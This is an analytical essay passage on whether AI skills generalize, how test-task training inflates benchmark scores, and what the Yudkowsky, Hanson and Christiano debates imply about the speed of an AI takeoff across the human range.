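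During pretraining, a model may become able to use a fact for one task but not for another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to use particular facts. It could complete sentences with them after about 70,000 training steps and answer ordinary multiple-choice questions after 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took 868,000 steps, and the model could check whether a statement was true only in a later stage of pretraining. Once a fact had appeared in one format, the model could use it in another by the expected time in 32 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the format.

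### Practice for the test

Developers can also raise scores by training a model on the kind of task that a test contains. The model sees many similar questions but, unlike when a test leaks, not the test questions themselves. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this practice contributed to the apparent progress of 56 models.

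Researchers compared language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Among models pretrained with equal computation, those from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than earlier ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

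To check the explanation, researchers gave copies of the older models the same practice and compared them with the originals. The copies scored about 9 and 22 points higher, close to the newer models' original lead. Question format also mattered. On two other tests, newer models had almost no lead when researchers scored the answer to which a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the text. The lead was 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed the options for the model to choose from.

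After the correction, the remaining differences between models' scores came mostly from pretraining computation. Models pretrained with more computation still scored higher, and a curve based on pretraining computation closely fitted the corrected scores. Three model families that had looked very different followed almost the same curve. The best score for a given amount of computation had improved since November 2023, but only about a sixth as much as in the uncorrected scores.

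This supports both sides of the dispute. Much of the newer models' lead came from practice for particular kinds of test, as on the task-based route. But pretraining had prepared the models for both tests, and a relatively small amount of practice revealed that preparation. A crossing is not false after the correction, since a model that has practised school mathematics can do more of it, but it is weaker evidence about skills the model has not practised.

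The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and they predate most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, about eighteen months of OpenAI's progress came from later training rather than additional pretraining.

### Buying skills one environment at a time

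Much of this later training takes place in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated settings with tasks and a way of grading them. For example, a model might have to summarize revenue by region in a copy of Excel. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report that tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, and that copies of office software are a growing part of the market.

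They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, enough for a thousand skills with at least 500 tasks each. A company could therefore improve a model at a very wide range of work even if training on one skill didn't improve any other.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers these purchases a sign that models generalize poorly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, companies would not need to teach them Excel or web browsing in advance. If models can't, advance training will not cover most jobs, because so much of the work is specific to a particular workplace. His example is a biologist who has to recognize a certain cell on slides.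 An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this, but Patel replies that nobody wants to build a training process for every such task in every laboratory.

He considers the objection that teaching a model a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers. That weakens his inference from the purchases, because even a model that learned new software quickly would be more useful if it already knew Excel. His point about tasks specific to one workplace is stronger, because a company can't train a model on all of them in advance.

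Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different explanation in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 interview with Patel. He compares the environments to the text used in pretraining. GPT-1 learned mostly from fiction and did not generalize well, while GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and began to do tasks it had not been trained to do. Reinforcement learning likewise started with mathematics contests and has since expanded to programming and many other tasks. Amodei says the aim is to get models to generalize, not to teach them every skill.

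*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly argues for variety. More tasks inside one environment may not prepare an agent for another with different rules, so developers need to vary the environments themselves. Among the people Barber and Denain interviewed, one founder said mathematics tasks do not transfer as well to other abilities, while a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

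Patel's argument leaves out an intermediate possibility, that practice helps with similar skills but not distant ones. Developers would then need environments for each group of similar skills, but not for every skill. The experiments so far fit this better than either extreme. But they do not refute Amodei, because most involved training a model in only one or a few domains, and he expects generalization to come from training on many.

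### Observations that would separate the explanations

A direct test would vary only the number of training environments. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 10,000 tasks in ten environments and another on 10,000 tasks in a thousand environments, using the same amount of computation. They would then test both in environments that neither had seen and compare them with a copy trained in those environments. If Amodei is right, the second copy should do better than the first and come closer to the third. If each skill needs its own training, the extra variety should make little difference.

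The results would depend on which environments were held out of training. A new spreadsheet program would test whether a model can transfer a skill to similar software, while negotiating a contract would test broader transfer. Researchers would also need to include work without an automatic grader. Amodei says models already generalize from tasks that a computer can check to tasks that it can't, but he allows that this generalization may remain incomplete.

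Total spending on environments is a poor guide, because companies would spend heavily under either explanation. A better test would be whether a company that had trained its model on one spreadsheet program still needed hundreds of tasks for the next. If the number of tasks needed for each new program kept falling, the model would be learning something general about software. Companies have records of this that outsiders generally lack.

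Outsiders can run a smaller test when a new model comes out. They can choose a task that the developers of the new model and the previous one probably didn't train for, and give both models the same short period of practice. If the new model learns the task faster or ends up better at it, its improvement extends beyond the skills its developer trained. The test requires models that outsiders can train, or tasks short enough to teach through examples in the prompt.

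## What participants in the takeoff debate conclude

People disagreed about whether intelligence is one general ability or many separate skills long before they could test the question on language models. Much of the disagreement concerns a diagram that Yudkowsky used in his lectures. He has since admitted, in light of language models, that one expectation associated with the diagram was wrong, but people still dispute what that error implies about takeoff.

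### The village idiot and Einstein

In his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. One runs from the village idiot to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The other has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end and continues far to the right. He argued for the second scale on the grounds that all human brains have nearly the same design, so whatever made Einstein a genius was a minor adjustment compared with the differences between a human and a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

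The essay is mainly about how much room there is above Einstein, and it gives no dates. It implies a fast crossing only if AI also moves along the scale at a fairly steady speed. Alexander's example in Slate Star Codex, in which AI reaches Einstein's level a day after it reaches the average person's, depends on this assumption. He had found the argument convincing because the gap between the two looks trivial by several measures, including the number of neurons and the amount of evolution needed to produce it.

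But closing a small gap in design can still take a lot of work. GPT-3 had almost the same design as GPT-2, yet it took about 300 times as much effective compute. One LessWrong reader tested the assumption that AI progresses at a steady speed by treating GPT-2 as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as somewhat above the village idiot. Those models came out four years apart, so a model at Einstein's level should have followed within about a year of GPT-4, but none did.

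### One architecture or many skills

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on a shared blog in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" jump in capability, taking weeks or hours. He thought a general architecture could make this possible, because improving it would improve the system at everything. Hanson thought ability consists mostly of many skills and pieces of knowledge that accumulate separately, so he expected gradual progress from many sources. The slow histories of chess and Go are typical if Hanson is right, but if Yudkowsky is right, they describe programs without the general architecture that could make a fast jump possible.

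Foundation models partly support each side of the debate. Leading models have similar designs and attempt almost any task, which a commenter in 2025 thought would have surprised Hanson in 2008. However, the models learned their skills from vast amounts of human writing and then from practice tasks that companies buy in bulk. The transfer experiments also found that practice helps much less in unfamiliar domains. Skills therefore still seem to accumulate piece by piece, although now within one system. Progress also hasn't been confined to one company, since models from three rival companies score within a few points of one another on GPQA Diamond.

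Yudkowsky gave another argument for a general architecture in a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He pointed out that evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could build nuclear plants. Only a modest number of genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees, so he concluded that a small change in design can add competence in many domains at once.

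Christiano argued that AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly than it did in human evolution, because developers try to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it doesn't explain what the path would look like under different selection. Both have a point. Human evolution shows that a sudden jump is possible, but a single case doesn't show how often developers would find the same kind of change.

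### Draughts, chess and Go against the picture

The 2022 forum question *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cited the history of AI as evidence against Yudkowsky's diagram. In draughts, chess and Go, machines took years or decades to get from the level of weak human players to beyond the best. The question included a guess that the gap between Magnus Carlsen and the median person at chess is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a "dumb human". It also listed things the median person cannot do at all, such as solving major open problems in physics.

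One reply called that list circular, because those problems are by definition at the limit of human ability and most people could not solve them however narrow the human range was. The author accepted this. Another reply attributed most of the gap to training, because a thousand years ago the median person could not write. This weakens the question as an objection to the diagram, which is about brains, but leaves it just as strong as evidence about AI, because AI has to match trained people to take over their work.

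The commenter who pointed to training also looked for a task that researchers had used to compare people with other animals. In a study from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a group, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. By ratio, the range among humans (5.5-fold) is wider than the gap between the children and the monkeys (1.9-fold). But age may account for much of the human range, so the study does not show how much adults differ.

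A further reply cited the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. But if a scientist's output is the product of five abilities that each vary threefold, the best person on all five produces 243 times as much as the worst. A machine that became three times as good at each ability would cross that range.

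AI could therefore cross the human range quickly even if the range is wide. AI Impacts finds that the range is large on tasks people care about, but similarly concludes that we can infer very little about the pace of AI without knowing where the variation comes from. The long histories of AI in the games are better evidence than the width of the range, because they include the time developers needed.

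### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the "tiny gap" chart had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he added that the gap was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research posted the exchange on LessWrong. He had long considered the claim the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI. Adam Scholl objected that the diagram was about the space above Einstein, and that recent progress has no bearing on that space. Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy, but Yudkowsky replied that Shlegeris had understood the tweet correctly. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently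 a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but had not changed his mind about the space above Einstein.

Seven percent of 75 years is just over five years, roughly the time since GPT-3. If AI's history starts in 1950, as his figure implies, the same measure gives 88 percent for chess (49 of the 56 years to 2006), at least 45 percent for Go and 5 percent for ImageNet. Language models are much closer to ImageNet than to the board games. But this measure makes recent crossings look shorter than earlier ones of the same length, since five years would have been half of AI's history in 1960. Five years also gives people much more time to prepare than the weeks or hours he had predicted in 2008.

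Some commenters doubted that the crossing had properly begun. One thought that in many professions, models still could not replace even the worst practitioners, though therapy and tutoring might be exceptions. Another pointed to Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and actual growth had not come close to that. On this view, the record so far comes from before takeoff and can't show how fast takeoff will be.

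### Four readings of the language-model record

The commenters' explanations for the slower-than-expected crossing lead to different forecasts and give the specialized cases different roles.

| Reading | Prediction | Role of the specialized cases |
|---|---|---|
| General systems also cross the human range slowly | steady gains, with years still needed near the top | kept |
| Vast knowledge substitutes for intelligence | people stay ahead where prior knowledge helps little; a gain in intelligence itself could have large effects | discarded as evidence about intelligence |
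| Imitation carries models quickly to human level, then progress slows | slower gains once models match the people they learned from | discounted below that level, kept above it |
| Current models lack something essential | a later system that has it could cross in days or weeks | discarded, along with the language models |

The language-model record clearly favours the view that general systems also cross the human range slowly, rather than in days. It fits that view less well if "slow" means decades, because models seem likely to go from average to top human performance on technical tests in about five years.

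The older cases may be a better guide to how much computing power must grow for AI to cross the human range than to how many years that will take. Chess programs needed eight or nine tenfold increases in computing power. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as Redwood estimates, it will increase tenfold about six times in five years, which is not far below the chess figure. At the threefold annual growth in Davidson's forecast, five years would give only 2.4 tenfold increases. The two measures also differ, because the chess figure counts computation during play, while effective compute counts training and includes better algorithms.

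One commenter suggested that performance depends on both knowledge and intelligence, and that a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Models have read far more than any person, including many descriptions of how to solve problems. If adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence does, models would move through the human range slowly, even though a small gain in intelligence would move them far along it.

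The commenter's evidence was that people learn from far fewer examples, improving much more than a program does from a thousand games of chess or Go. Someone pointed out in reply that developers had put little effort into making game programs learn from less data, because self-play easily generates more. Those programs are also roughly a hundred times smaller than language models, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. The difference may therefore reflect developers' priorities more than a limit of the method.

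ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test, because it rewards working out unfamiliar games in few actions. At its higher effort settings, GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's estimate for the average person, even with the Standard harness. This counts against the view that models succeed only where they have a large store of relevant knowledge, though practice on similar games may have helped. Before its first game, Astra had already learned from far more text than any person could read, so the result doesn't show that models train efficiently.

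It is also unclear whether knowledge and intelligence are separate quantities. The commenter wondered whether intelligence might just be knowledge of how to solve problems. Another replied that human infants differ from young chimpanzees more in how readily they copy others than in general problem-solving. If intelligence is largely accumulated know-how, the record of language models is direct evidence about it, and there is less reason to expect a separate ingredient to produce a sudden gain.

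Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that models quickly reached roughly human level because developers could train them on the internet, which is full of ordinary people's writing. A comparable collection of work by the smartest people is much harder to assemble, so progress beyond ordinary ability depends on slow, deliberate research. In Ruthenis's view, the training data causes this slowdown, not a wide gap between ordinary people and geniuses.

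Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model can surpass the people it imitates. If ten doctors each know a different tenth of the rare diseases, a model that learns from all ten can recognize more of them than any one doctor can. This wouldn't help with a disease that none of them knows, so imitation could take a model past every individual while leaving it within what people collectively know.

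Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ruthenis that measured progress had not slowed. METR's time horizons kept growing, if anything faster, after developers stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs. The 2026 data support his view. The latest doubling time, although reported second-hand, is about half the earlier one, and OpenAI's agents improved almost as quickly on the company's own research tasks.

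Ruthenis answered that time horizons were the wrong measure. A single training run takes a network from random numbers to roughly human ability within months, and he was comparing that with the years of research needed to go further. By that comparison, progress beyond roughly human ability is slow even if the trend across models is smooth. But a forecaster who wants to know how much warning people will get needs the trend across models, and Greenblatt has better evidence about that trend.

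Developers have added other methods to imitation, so the lack of a slowdown does not prove that imitation has no limit. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI kept reusing one pretrained model, much of the company's progress came from later training. Go programs similarly moved from learning from human games to playing against themselves. A narrower version of Ruthenis's view could therefore still be right, in which progress continues where models can practise and check their answers but slows elsewhere. METR's finding that models designed no useful new evaluations fits this version, but one result does not show a trend.

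**Language models may lack something essential.** Ruthenis also doubted that language models work enough like human minds for their record to be good evidence about general AI. He still expects something like Yudkowsky's diagram once developers build a system that works more like a human mind. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2021, when he called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". He thought its training method memorizes simple patterns very quickly, which lets a model cover many domains without a chimpanzee's depth.

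The speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* asks why artificial networks are "smart in such stupid ways" and proposes that a different way of training very large networks could make them more like brains. If this worked, models might improve suddenly, and neither chess programs nor today's language models would be a good guide to what followed.

The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system can make strange mistakes and still have outstanding general intelligence. Such mistakes alone are therefore weak evidence that something is missing. The paper also argues that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not establish broad ability. Its argument undermines the claim that models have reached the level of the village idiot, since models may not belong at any one point on a human scale.

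People who hold this view need to name the missing part in advance, or they can dismiss any result by saying the system still lacks it. Long-term memory is a reasonable candidate, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If a later model learned on the job as people do and then took several more years to match the best experts, that would count against a fast crossing.

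### Forecasters' records

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that its median expert appeared to substantially underestimate progress, judging by recent benchmark results. That result is a reason to distrust confident predictions that models are about to stall. But the results on many benchmarks often come from the same few models, so an expert whose forecasts were too low on ten benchmarks may have made one mistake about the pace of development rather than ten.

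*The Bias Still Making Some Experts Underestimate LLMs* suggests how such mistakes arise. It quotes someone doing novel work who found that a model could go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid" when a problem fell outside its training data. The essay's author had noticed similar failures, but they became harder to find as models improved. He doesn't rule out an eventual plateau, but he warns against treating a current weakness as a permanent limit.

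Yudkowsky has erred in the other direction, expecting AI to go from the village idiot to Einstein much faster than it has. But he also mentioned winning the one clear bet his peers had made against him on this question, presumably the bet with Christiano about AI at the Mathematical Olympiad. Such a win is modest evidence, because if one forecaster gives an event twice the probability that another does, its occurrence only doubles the odds in favour of the first forecaster's view.

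A commenter who reread part of the 2021 discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky thought Christiano came out slightly ahead, because he had expected more revenue and investment before general AI and smoother progress in programming. The commenter found it hard to judge, partly because Yudkowsky had avoided confident predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* considers how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, but its author later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly. Neither man's record settles how fast a future system will cross the human range, because the predictions people can check so far concern systems that at least some participants do not count as general AI.
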